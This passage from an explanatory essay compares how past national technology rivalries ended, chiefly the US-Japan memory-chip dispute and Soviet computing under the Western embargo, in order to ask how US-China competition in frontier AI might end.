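# How past technology rivalries between nations ended, and whether frontier AI competition could end the same way

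## How a technology rivalry between nations can end

In a technology rivalry, governments treat the lead in some technology as a national interest and try to win it. They may spend on research grants, subsidies and state purchases, protect domestic industry, usually with tariffs or quotas, or restrict foreigners' access to goods or know-how. Seven such rivalries since the 1950s are documented well enough to compare: the American and Japanese fight over memory chips, the Soviet effort to match Western computers, the contest in vector supercomputers, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the race to the Moon, the contest to build a supersonic airliner, and the long dispute over Airbus and Boeing. Most of them stopped or at least cooled, for different reasons.

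Governments have some reason to care about falling behind in technology. Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia, which lagged, managed 7 percent over the same period. Britain and Germany's greater wealth turned into military power.

An arms race is narrower than a technology rivalry, because states build weapons against each other and each responds to the other's purchases. Scharre uses a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires the military budgets of roughly comparable rivals to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of the rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put ordinary growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more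 than 10 percent, sometimes 20 to 25. The term probably can't be defined that precisely. According to War on the Rocks, the strategist Colin Gray, whose own 1971 definition was widely used, reviewed 25 years of scholarship and concluded that nobody could define it usefully. Still, what each side is buying is usually enough to distinguish an arms race from a technology rivalry. Memory chips and airliners threaten nobody directly, and a government can support them without touching its defence budget. The Moon race is a borderline case because its early rockets came out of missile programmes.

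Allies can also be technology rivals. *Strategic Rivalries* (Echevarria, 2026) reserves the term "strategic rivalry" for states that put weakening one particular opponent ahead of their other interests, have little regard for bargaining, and have disputes that may turn military. Washington and Moscow fit this definition. Washington's rivalries with Tokyo in the 1980s and with the governments behind Airbus do not, because they were disputes between allies about industries.

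A technology rivalry also differs from ordinary competition between firms, and the difference lies in how governments act. When the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy the American chipmaker Fairchild, the deal was ordinary business until the defence and commerce secretaries asked the White House to block it on national security grounds. Fujitsu gave up in 1987. Governments have since moved further in this direction. The review *Managing technological sovereignty* reports that research published after 2018 overwhelmingly finds that states now treat semiconductors as a security matter first and an economic one second.

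The largest technology rivalry of 2026 is between the United States and China in frontier AI, which means building the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named "dominance in this global race" as the goal. Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote that phrase in *The AI Race Isn't Real* and deny that there is a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet look bent on racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and on November 19 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. But just before that meeting, according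 to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its export controls (legal limits on selling specified goods abroad) on advanced AI chips for China.

### Three exits

An exit is the way a technology rivalry ends or becomes less intense. One kind of exit is synthesis, in which the rivals combine or coordinate their efforts through a joint programme, a commercial partnership, shared rules or agreed limits. For example, Americans and Russians raced each other to the Moon and later built a space station together.

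A market shift ends a rivalry when changes in demand, technology or suppliers mean that the contested product no longer determines who leads. The American firm Cray and Japanese firms competed in vector supercomputers, which used costly custom processors to work through long rows of numbers at once. Their rivalry lasted until buyers turned to machines built from many cheap standard processors.

In a collapse, one side loses the means or the will to continue. The Soviet attempt to keep up with Western computing ended with the Soviet Union. A collapse can also be a state conceding its rival's superiority without a fight, which the statistical studies of how interstate rivalries end that Echevarria draws on put in the same class as the fall of a state.

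These endings can look alike because in all of them somebody stops spending. After a market shift, the winner loses interest too because the product no longer decides who is ahead, whereas after a collapse the winner still has something valuable. A synthesis requires two parties that could both have continued, at least for a while.

Real cases usually mix the three. The rivalry between the United States and Japan in memory chips did, so any claim that a single cause ended it needs an argument. Washington and Tokyo signed a trade agreement, which was a grudging synthesis. South Korean firms then took much of the market from the Japanese, and Japan's economy stalled after 1990, which left its chipmakers with less money to compete.

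### Ends, pauses and replacements

Few of these rivalries have a definite end date. They have usually ended when spending falls, governments lift their restrictions, or leaders stop treating the lead as a national interest, but any one of these signs can mislead. A budget may shrink because of a recession, a restriction may stay in force for years because nobody bothers to repeal it, and politicians may stop talking about a rivalry that their ministries still fund. It is safe to conclude that a rivalry has ended only when the signs agree, and even then there may be no winner. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) calls the space race inconclusive, since the Soviets put the first human in space and the Americans reached the Moon first; both countries then drew back from further human exploration for decades. Firms keep competing for customers long after the rivalry between governments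 has ended.

It is hard to tell whether a rivalry has ended or only paused. In *What is Strategic Rivalry?* (2026), Echevarria dates the American rivalry with communist China from 1949 to 1972 and again from 1996, and calls the interval "remission". An observer in 1990 would have thought the rivalry was over, because it had been absent for eighteen years. Echevarria also dates the end of the American rivalry with Moscow to 1991 and its return to after 2007.

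What remains in place is a better guide to whether a rivalry has ended than the number of quiet years, which can never prove that it has. If the laws, the subsidised plants and the grievance all survive, a new government can restart the contest with little new spending. Something like this has happened more than once between the governments backing Airbus and Boeing.

A rivalry can also end by replacement, when one rival drops out and another takes its place. In the 1980s American policymakers feared that Japan would overtake the United States in chips and computers. That fear had faded by the mid-1990s, but today they have much the same fear about China. The rivalry with Japan ended by any of the signs above, yet American policymakers never stopped treating a lead in chips as a matter of state, or stopped only briefly. A reader who looks only at the two original rivals will miss this.

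### Four questions for every case

A rivalry can end because the prize loses its value. Some prizes can be won only once. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the space race had a clear finish, a flag on the Moon, and after the first landing no other country could be first. Other prizes turn out to be worth less than the competitors thought. In Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives the example of a process for making cheap wrought iron that Britain developed in the late 1700s. Iron goods never made up a large share of British exports, and the main effect on growth came only around 1815, when iron machinery spread. Later in the 1800s, Britain, France and Germany were ahead of the United States in science and built very sophisticated machine tools, but the United States gained most from such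 tools because it used them in more industries. If Ding is right, governments often compete to be first at something when they would gain more from using it widely. They can keep competing this way for a long time, however, because leaders' belief in the prize's value sustains the rivalry.

*Could the funders stop?* Each of these efforts depends on funders, such as a legislature, a ministry or a firm's shareholders, and some can stop more easily than others. Large programmes survive a good deal of bad news. The V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors, crashed four times during development and killed 30 service members, but the Defense Department continued with it even though no foreign competitor was forcing the pace. One crash killed 19, after the programme had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic problem behind it, according to a government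 investigation that Scharre cites. A foreign competitor makes stopping harder because of what the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978 as the security dilemma: much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, so each has a reason to continue for as long as the other does. Whether funders could stop therefore depends both on obstacles at home and on whether they dared to stop while a rival continued.

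Rivalries last longer when the two sides can't see what each other is doing. Scharre notes that Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fears about French work on poison gas; both armies ended up with more suffering and no significant advantage. Being able to see the other side's work matters most for a synthesis, because a promise to hold back is worth little if nobody can check it, and checking depends heavily on what there is to observe. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology with encryption. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, test explosions and delivery systems, all of which are physical. Encryption is mostly knowledge and software, and although American export rules probably slowed its spread, motivated users got hold of it anyway.

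The evidence in Krugman's *Competitiveness* (1994) suggests that a rich country can lose a good deal of an industry without becoming poor. Krugman argued that countries, unlike companies, do not go out of business, and that the big industrial economies are one another's best customers as well as competitors. He checked the fear that America was growing poorer by losing to Japan and Europe. If foreign competition were doing the damage, the purchasing power of American output would have grown much more slowly than output itself. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour of work grew by 0.73 percent a year and its purchasing power by 0.65 percent. Weaker productivity at home accounted for about 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth since the 1960s.

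Krugman allowed one major exception, the standing rivalry among nations for status and power. A government that accepts the loss of a market may still refuse to accept humiliation, or a loss that seems to make its safety depend on another state. Echevarria wants the United States to win its rivalries, but concedes that a rival may go to war if it loses too much of its capacity to compete too quickly.

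### What seven cases can support

Ashton Carter, a former American defence secretary, called reasoning from history "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers", as quoted in The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025). The article's example is the Munich agreement of 1938, which opponents of almost any concession to a dictator still bring up. They are sometimes right, but they cannot tell when from one vivid case.

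Seven cases are better than one, but all seven were chosen because the rivalry stopped or cooled. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how this kind of selection can mislead. Scholars of economic development had studied a handful of fast-growing countries, including Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, and concluded that repressing organised labour helped growth because all their governments did it. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Among the East Asian countries alone, repression accounted statistically for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across a broad sample of developing countries, it accounted for only 7 percent, and more repression went with very slightly slower growth. The earlier scholars had missed this because they had not looked at slow-growing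 countries, which repressed labour just as often.

The same could easily happen with rivalries. Finding that every contest that ended had an unhappy finance ministry would prove little, since contests that dragged on presumably had unhappy finance ministries too. On Geddes's argument, a set of this kind can still explain differences among its own cases, such as why one contest ended in a shared space station and another in a market that had moved elsewhere. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, add that any charge of bias depends on the outcome at issue and the comparison intended. The seven cases are a badly skewed sample of rivalries but a much less skewed sample of endings.

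There are also only seven cases. Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen combinations of answers, so at least nine combinations must go unobserved. The cases are not independent of one another either. The United States is a party to all seven. Japan is a party to three, and the last years of those three coincided with the stall in the Japanese economy, so one event can look like three pieces of evidence.

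In each case several causes acted at once, and history can't be rerun with one of them removed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and found the same complaints about missing counterfactuals and single cases. Hatz still defends the practice, arguing that old cases supply concepts and warnings, and help people consider proposals that would otherwise sound extreme, even if the old technology doesn't closely resemble the new one. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a remedy turns out to have worked only because of some feature the new technology lacks.

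## Memory chips: the United States and Japan, 1978 to 1996

A dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chip holds the data a computer is currently using. DRAMs made up only 7 percent of American chip purchases in 1985, but no other chip sold in larger numbers. One maker's DRAM can replace another's, and *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes a market close to perfect competition, in which sellers compete mainly on price. Irwin, an economist, worked in 1986 and 1987 for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, whose staff doubted the American chipmakers' complaints.

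A new generation of DRAM came out about every three years, with four times the capacity of the last. The 16K chip, which stored about 16,000 bits, appeared in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982. Once the new chip costs no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old chip can vanish within months, so a firm has only a few years to recover what it spent on research and plant. Because the labour and materials in each chip cost little, it is worth producing even when prices are very low. Costs also fall with practice. Bown (2020), in *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War*, cites an estimate that the cost of a DRAM fell by about 20 percent each time cumulative output doubled. Prices therefore crash whenever demand dips, and the firms that kept building are in the best position afterwards.

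### How Japanese firms took the market

The American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 percent to about 75. Japanese firms made most of these gains after recessions. American producers had been cautious about building new factories after the slump of 1974–75, and they couldn't keep up when demand returned in 1977. Japanese firms met that demand, and by 1979 they had 40 percent of the market for 16K chips. They kept investing through the next recession and had 70 percent of the market for the newer 64K chip by the end of 1981.

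From 1978 to 1985, Japanese chipmakers invested about 28 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, compared with 16 percent for American firms. Most of the Japanese chipmakers were divisions of large electronics companies, such as NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, which used many of the chips themselves and had close ties to a big bank. The typical American rival was a mid-sized firm that sold little but chips and had to cut back when money ran short. Quality mattered too. In 1981 a speaker from Hewlett-Packard told an industry conference that the company had found many fewer defects in Japanese 16K chips than in American ones. American producers heatedly denied this but later had to admit it.

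They preferred to blame the Japanese government. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had put $200 million into joint research laboratories between 1976 and 1979. Irwin considers this sum modest, and notes that in 1986 the American government spent ten times as much on semiconductor research as Japan's did, though mostly for defence.

In 1985, American shipments of microcomputers, which had grown fivefold since 1981, fell by 8 percent, and the DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent. A 256K chip that cost $31 in early 1984 cost $3 by the middle of 1985. Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAMs, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron, a small company in Boise, Idaho, were the only American firms still making DRAMs for general sale. Japanese firms also lost money and laid people off. An American government working group attributed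 three-quarters of the American chipmakers' lost revenue that year to falling demand and a quarter to lost market share.

### The complaints of 1985 and the agreement of 1986

American chipmakers took two complaints to Washington. One was dumping, or selling abroad below cost or below the home price, which an importing country may counter with duties. The other was how little they could sell in Japan. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), pointed out that American firms made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States, 55 percent in Europe and 11 percent in Japan. Japan had removed its formal quotas in 1975, but the American share of its market had hardly changed in the decade since.

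In June 1985 the SIA petitioned for action under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. It could not name any current government measure that kept foreign chips out of Japan. Its evidence, which government economists considered weak, was the market shares, past protection, and the habit among Japanese electronics firms of buying from one another.

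The dumping cases were more dangerous for Japan because the law set a deadline of about 280 days. Micron filed one on 64K DRAMs that June. In September Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor filed another on EPROMs, memory chips that store data more permanently. In December the Commerce Department itself opened a third, on DRAMs of 256K and above. By March 1986 the department had calculated that Japanese firms were selling the newer DRAMs about 40 percent too cheaply on average. It had compared American prices with its own estimate of full costs plus a profit of at least 8 percent, so the figure doesn't show that the firms sold at a loss. The one Japanese firm that supplied usable profit figures on 64K chips had earned more than 8 percent.

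Hardly anyone except Micron wanted the duties to take effect. They would have raised chip prices only in the United States, so American computer makers would have paid more than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers would still have faced cheap Japanese chips abroad. Japanese exporters preferred to limit their sales and keep the extra revenue from higher prices. Negotiators reached a deal shortly before midnight on July 30, 1986, and the two governments signed it in September.

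Under the agreement, Japanese exporters reported their costs to the Commerce Department, which then set a minimum price for each firm every quarter. The obligation on sales to other countries was vaguer. The text, published as GATT's *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), commits Tokyo to "take appropriate actions" against underpriced exports to the United States, but for third countries only to "monitor, as appropriate" costs and prices. (GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was the world trade treaty of the time.)

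On access to Japan's market, the public text contains little more than a promise to "impress upon" Japanese firms the need to buy foreign chips. In a secret side letter, which Irwin reprints, Tokyo recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years, and added that it "considers that this can be realized". The letter can be read as a forecast or as a promise. Clyde Prestowitz, who had worked on the dispute at the Commerce Department and wanted a firm target, later complained that free-market scruples had stopped American negotiators from naming a figure. Irwin disagrees, because the US trade representative, Clayton Yeutter, had asked outright for 20 percent in Tokyo that May.

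Keeping Japan's commitment secret let both governments deny that they had agreed to managed trade, in which governments set targets for prices or market shares. It also meant that the U.S. government had to hold Japan to a commitment it couldn't publish.

### Enforcement

MITI now had to make private firms charge more and buy foreign chips, but it had no legal power to compel either. It issued forecasts of supply and demand to persuade firms to trim output, and firms that ignored them might wait longer for export licences. Traders still bought chips cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and drove them over the American border. A car boot supposedly held about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 was worth more than $40,000 a trip.

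In the second half of 1986, foreign firms had 8.6 percent of the Japanese market, almost the same share as before the agreement. In March 1987, the CIA lured sales agents for the Japanese firm Oki Electric into selling DRAMs in Hong Kong below the minimum price, and American officials showed the invoices to Japanese negotiators. The Senate voted 93 to 0 to call for enforcement of the agreement. On March 27, Reagan's *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement* announced tariffs, citing continued dumping in third countries and a lack of progress on access to Japan's market.

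The 100 percent tariffs took effect on April 17 and applied to $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools. The administration assigned $135 million of that total to dumping and $165 million to market access. Bown calculates that the tariffs covered less than 0.4 percent of American goods imports from Japan. They still came as a shock because the United States had not retaliated against Japan in this way since the Second World War. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased, because Japanese firms now had a reason to follow the ministry's instructions. The administration lifted the dumping tariffs in two steps by November 1987 but kept the market-access tariffs until 1991.

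### Who gained and who paid

In February 1987 MITI had asked firms to cut output by 10 percent, and after the tariffs they largely complied. The SIA accused MITI of creating "artificial shortages", having wanted higher prices without lower production, which is difficult to achieve. Prestowitz found it ironic that American believers in free trade had, in effect, asked Japan to run a cartel.

Then demand for computers recovered. DRAM prices normally fall steeply after a chip's introduction, but the 256K chip went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes the jump mainly to demand, but the cutbacks had also discouraged Japanese firms from adding capacity, and there are signs that these firms had begun to share out the market among themselves. In 1989, when MITI was intervening less, DRAM prices in the United States were still well above the official minimum.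 EPROMs had minimum prices too, but their prices didn't jump in the same way. American firms had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese firms had much less power to raise the price.

Japanese producers made an estimated $1.2 billion in profit on one-megabit DRAMs in 1988 alone, which they could spend on developing the next generation.

High prices also helped South Korean firms, which the agreement didn't cover. Samsung had decided to make DRAMs in 1983, using technology licensed from Micron, so the agreement can't explain why it entered the industry. But newcomers to the industry faced high costs and sudden price crashes, and the agreement gave Samsung several years of high prices. By Bown's figures, South Korea's share of American semiconductor imports rose from roughly 8 percent in 1988 to 15 percent in 1989, though a change in customs categories between those years makes the comparison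 imprecise.

The American firms that had left the DRAM market didn't return. In 1989 several of them planned a joint manufacturer called U.S. Memories, with IBM's support. The plan collapsed in January 1990 because the venture couldn't raise enough money and big buyers such as Apple wouldn't commit to buying its chips. Texas Instruments and Micron, the two American firms still making DRAMs, did very well. DRAMs reportedly brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years.

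Irwin cites a rough calculation of the overall result by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott. American chipmakers gained $260 million in producer surplus, which is what sellers receive beyond the least they would have accepted. American buyers lost $1.2 billion in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. The net American loss was therefore about $940 million. Foreign chipmakers gained $835 million. Of every dollar that buyers lost, about 70 cents went to foreign producers and 22 cents to American ones. The rest benefited no one, because it came from chips that people would have bought at the lower price but didn't.

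Foreign producers gained so much because the agreement raised prices by restricting exports. They therefore kept the part of the increase that the US Treasury would have collected under a tariff.

Hufbauer and Elliott also estimated that American chipmakers employed about 2,300 more people because of the agreement, or more than $500,000 of consumer losses per job. Another rough estimate, by Arthur Denzau in 1988, was that every job saved in DRAMs eliminated one in computer manufacturing. These estimates depend on how much of the price rise is attributed to the agreement, and they exclude the value of still having an American memory industry at the end. Still, they could be off by a good deal without closing the gap between $260 million and $1.2 billion.

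### Computer makers organise

Chips had risen from 6.4 percent of the value of American computer makers' output in 1982 to 15 percent in 1986, so higher memory prices hurt them. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the Brookings Institution, estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. Yet computer makers had hardly resisted in 1985 and 1986. The American Electronics Association, which included both computer makers and chipmakers, had backed the SIA's petition because other electronics firms hoped for similar access to the Japanese market.

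In early 1989 the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem founded a separate group, the Computer Systems Policy Project, and invited other manufacturers to join for $50,000 each. They copied the SIA's methods by keeping the staff small and having chief executives do the lobbying. IBM belonged to both groups because it made chips for its own machines and also bought many.

Japan had already dropped one part of the agreement, the monitoring of its chip prices in third countries, after a GATT panel ruled in 1988 that this monitoring broke the GATT treaty. The European Community had complained that it raised costs for European firms that bought Japanese chips.

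With the agreement due to expire in 1991, the trade representative's office told the chipmakers and the computer makers to settle their differences themselves. In October 1990 they announced a joint position. They declared the dumping provisions a "success", which allowed both sides to agree that the Commerce Department should stop collecting cost data and setting minimum prices. The computer makers cared little about the 20 percent target as long as nobody enforced it at their expense, so the joint position kept it and allowed an extra year to meet it. The two governments adopted much the same terms in June 1991. They moved the 20 percent target from the secret letter into the public text and stated that it was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". Washington removed the last of the 1987 tariffs in return for the new text.

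Few people expected Japan to reach the target. The foreign share had been only 13.4 percent in early 1991, and in March 1992 the SIA warned that the agreement was close to failure. But the share reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of 1992. When it slipped to nearly 18 percent in mid-1993, the new trade representative, Mickey Kantor, demanded emergency consultations, although the agreement expressly did not guarantee any share. A MITI official told the *Wall Street Journal* that Japan would "never again negotiate a semiconductor-type arrangement".

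### The council that replaced the agreement

In 1996 the United States expected to renew the chip agreement again, but Japan proposed an international council of industry associations instead. *Bilateral Japan-US Relationship in the 1980s* (Nurcan, 2022) attributes the proposal partly to Japan's experience of bargaining alone with a country that was both its protector and its biggest customer. Including Europeans and Koreans would leave Japan less exposed to American pressure. The Americans also had less reason to insist on renewal, because their firms had overtaken Japan's in world chip sales in 1993 and the end of the Cold War had weakened the argument that foreign chips endangered American defence.

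The governments settled on August 2, 1996, two days after the old agreement expired. The new arrangement had no target share, but at an early meeting the council's members prepared reports for their governments on foreign firms' market shares and on joint ventures, according to Semiconductor Digest. Clinton (1996), in *Statement on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Agreement*, could therefore still tell American chipmakers that somebody was monitoring their access to Japan.

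A broader agreement in 1999 gave the World Semiconductor Council its present form. The associations of Taiwan and China joined later. According to *Semiconductors*, a page from the US trade representative's office, an association can join only if its government has eliminated semiconductor tariffs or committed to do so quickly.

The World Semiconductor Council still meets, even though Washington now restricts sales of advanced chips to China. At its 30th meeting, in Geneva on June 11, 2026, Lisa Su of AMD led the American delegation and Li Wei of China Key System led the Chinese one (World Semiconductor Council, 2026). They discussed training, chemicals, counterfeits and customs duties. The council was struggling with subsidies, which are closer to what governments fight about. It had reviewed 42 support programmes with the governments in earlier years, but the governments had planned no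 subsidy workshop for 2026 and disagreed about what counted as support. The council's member associations agreed to meet next in Shanghai in May 2027.

### Why the rivalry cooled

Defenders of the agreement, including the Clinton administration, said it had helped save the American chip industry and had opened Japan's market. Their case is strongest on Japan. The American share of that market had stayed near 10 percent for a decade after Japan removed its quotas, but the foreign share more than doubled within about six years of the side letter. Johnson (1996) acknowledges in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the foreign share was above 29 percent by May 1996. Irwin, a critic of the agreement, thinks MITI's pressure on buyers and the greater presence of American firms in Japan probably explain the rise to 20 percent,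 with some help at the end from Japan's weak economy. Irwin rejects the explanation that Japanese buyers simply wanted more of what Americans made best, because the detailed sales figures don't support it.

But American firms didn't get all of the gain. Nurcan notes that the target covered chips from any foreign country, and argues that South Korean and Taiwanese firms made most of the new sales. That argument is hard to reconcile with Irwin's account.

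Johnson attributes the American recovery to joint ventures, which grew from fewer than a dozen in 1991 to more than three dozen in 1994, and insists that they would have happened without the 1991 agreement. But Johnson also writes that the agreement's wording set off an "avalanche" of joint ventures and calmed firms' fears of antitrust suits. If so, the agreement deserves some credit for the recovery.

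The agreement probably did less for the industry as a whole. Its minimum prices covered mainly DRAMs, which most American firms had already given up, and EPROMs. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) concludes that American firms did well to leave memory for microprocessors and custom-designed chips, and that the agreement had little to do with it. The dates support this, since Intel and the others left DRAMs in 1985, a year before the agreement. The memory market, most of which Japanese firms had won, then became less important. Its growth slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92, while sales of microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year. Those chips were also more profitable, because they depend on designs that competitors can't simply copy.

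Sematech, a research consortium that American chipmakers formed in 1987 to improve manufacturing, is unlikely to have decided the outcome, though some Americans credit it. The Defense Department gave it $100 million a year for five years from 1988. In 1989 that was about 0.4 percent of the industry's shipments. The money went into production methods, which may have helped firms make their new products well, but the American advantage by the early 1990s was largely in design.

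South Korean competition prevented Japan from keeping the market it had won, though it didn't revive American firms. By the mid-1990s Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer. The high prices that the agreement helped to create had made it easier for Samsung to get started, which nobody in Washington had intended.

Japan's slump after 1990 came too late to have started the reversal. American firms' share of the world market had stopped falling in the mid-1980s, and Samsung was already expanding. But the slump may well have made the Japanese decline steeper, because Japanese firms had won by investing through downturns, and this one lasted much longer than earlier ones.

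On this evidence, the rivalry ended mainly because the market shifted. The agreements of 1991 and 1996 were a synthesis of sorts, but they became easy to reach only as memory chips mattered less to the Americans. The two governments had negotiated the first agreement while the chips still mattered a great deal, and it led to tariffs within eight months.

American complaints about memory chips then turned to other countries. In 1992 Micron filed a dumping case against Samsung, its former licensee, and against Hyundai and Goldstar. South Korea offered an agreement like Japan's, with measurable increases in purchases of American chips, but Micron opposed it and the US government did not pursue it. The Commerce Department initially put Samsung's dumping margin at 87 percent, then cut it to 0.74 percent after obtaining the firm's actual costs. Further cases against Taiwanese and South Korean producers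 followed until the early 2000s. During the last of these, the Justice Department was also investigating DRAM makers for conspiring to keep prices high, and Samsung eventually paid a $300 million fine.

Bown thinks these disputes faded partly because there was less left to protect. The United States took 27 percent of the world's semiconductor imports in 1995 and 5 percent in 2019. By then, most of the factories that put chips into phones and computers were in Asia.

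## Soviet computers and chips under the Western embargo

The Soviet Union started building computers only slightly later than Britain and the United States. Its first electronic computer to keep its program in memory, the MESM, ran in 1951, two years after Britain's EDSAC and a year after the first American machines of this kind. No other country in continental Europe had one yet, according to Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979). The English edition of Malinovsky's *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (2010) reports that Russian and Western historians now agree that the early Soviet designs were largely original.

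The gap between American and Soviet computing opened during the 1950s, when American firms discovered how many computers they could sell to offices. Companies such as IBM and Burroughs already sold adding machines and punched-card calculators to businesses, and the same customers soon wanted computers to process their records. The Soviet Union had no comparable industry, and its planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific and engineering calculations. Between 1960 and 1963, IBM built more than 14,000 machines of its 1400 series. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistor version, the M-220, in about 15 years. The Soviet armed forces used the M-20 and could have insisted on something better. Because they knew what the American military was doing with computers, Goodman infers that they chose not to.

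In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev backed a new centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, a closed town near Moscow. Two of its promoters called themselves Philip Staros and Joseph Berg. *Physics Today* (1985) identified them as the American engineers Alfred Sarant and Joel Barr, who had belonged to the same Communist Party cell as Julius Rosenberg, executed in 1953 for atomic espionage. According to *The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics*, the centre's first products matched those made elsewhere in the world, but it fell behind later.

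But copying started early. CPU Shack's *Soviet's First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) quotes the historian Chris Miller on Boris Malin, a Soviet specialist who returned from a year in Pennsylvania with one of the first integrated circuits Texas Instruments sold. Alexander Shokin, who ran Soviet microelectronics, examined it under a microscope and told his engineers to copy it.

### The decision to copy IBM

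IBM's System/360 was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs, so a customer could buy a bigger machine without rewriting software. Soviet factories were making at least six separate lines of computers in the mid-1960s, and the 1966 economic plan called for a single compatible family, which became known as Ryad ("row").

In January 1967 an official commission decided that the new Unified System computers should copy a foreign model's structure exactly, so that they could run its software. Nobody in the Soviet Union had seriously tried to write an operating system of comparable scope, and copying would provide one immediately. V. K. Levin, the engineer who led the pilot project, gives this account in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*.

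Officials did not settle on IBM's design until the end of 1969. They had hoped for French help, but the French produced no usable plan. They also considered buying licences from ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany, whose similar machines cost less than IBM's. The government did not provide the foreign currency in time. Kuzminskiy notes that Soviet enterprises could not license IBM's operating system in 1967 either. But IBM's documentation was so plentiful that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. Five East European countries joined the project in 1969.

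Researchers still disagree about the decision to copy the IBM 360. *How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) concludes from newly declassified archives that ministries put their own interests first and that the leadership ignored alternatives from leading scientists. Mikhail Sulim, the official who had started the Ryad project, later said that of the two paths open to them, "we chose the wrong one". Levin still defends the choice, partly because ICL and Siemens themselves fell further behind IBM. According to Kuzminskiy, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the copying of the 360 a great American victory.

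### The embargo and its leaks

The United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from the start of the Cold War. They coordinated their national rules through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which they set up in 1949 and 1950. Its lists covered computers, microelectronics, nuclear reactors, missile and aviation technology, and goods with both civilian and military uses.

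CoCom had no founding treaty. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, write that of its 17 members, only the United States controlled what foreign buyers did with its goods after the first sale. Many exporters wanted Soviet customers, and governments often overlooked evasions. The United States relaxed its rules in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later.

The Soviet government ran a large programme to get around the controls. From 1976 to 1980 it met more than 3,500 requests from its industrial ministries for specific equipment or documents, according to figures later published by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 percent of the items they acquired in the West were under export control.

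The best-known breach involved machine tools. In 1987, according to Mastanduno (2025), American analysts found unusually advanced propeller designs that made Soviet submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets the milling equipment, which the Norwegian trade ministry had listed as spare parts for a civilian plant. The machine tools cost about $17 million. Merton says in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* that the American damage estimate of $30 billion rested mainly on the exaggerated claim that the whole American nuclear submarine fleet would need replacing.

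### How far behind

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), a secret report the agency has since released, is the best single survey of the gap. It compares the dates when equivalent American and Soviet civilian products first reached users. The table adds some earlier and later comparisons.

| Date | What is compared | Soviet lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program computer, against Britain's | 2 years | Goodman |
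| 1964 | M-220 transistor computer, against the American Philco S-2000 | About 6 years | Goodman |
| 1970s | Ryad mainframes, against IBM's 360 and 370 | 7 to 8 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Memory chips | 3 to 5 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years | CIA |
| 1984 | Magnetic disk storage | About 10 years | CIA |
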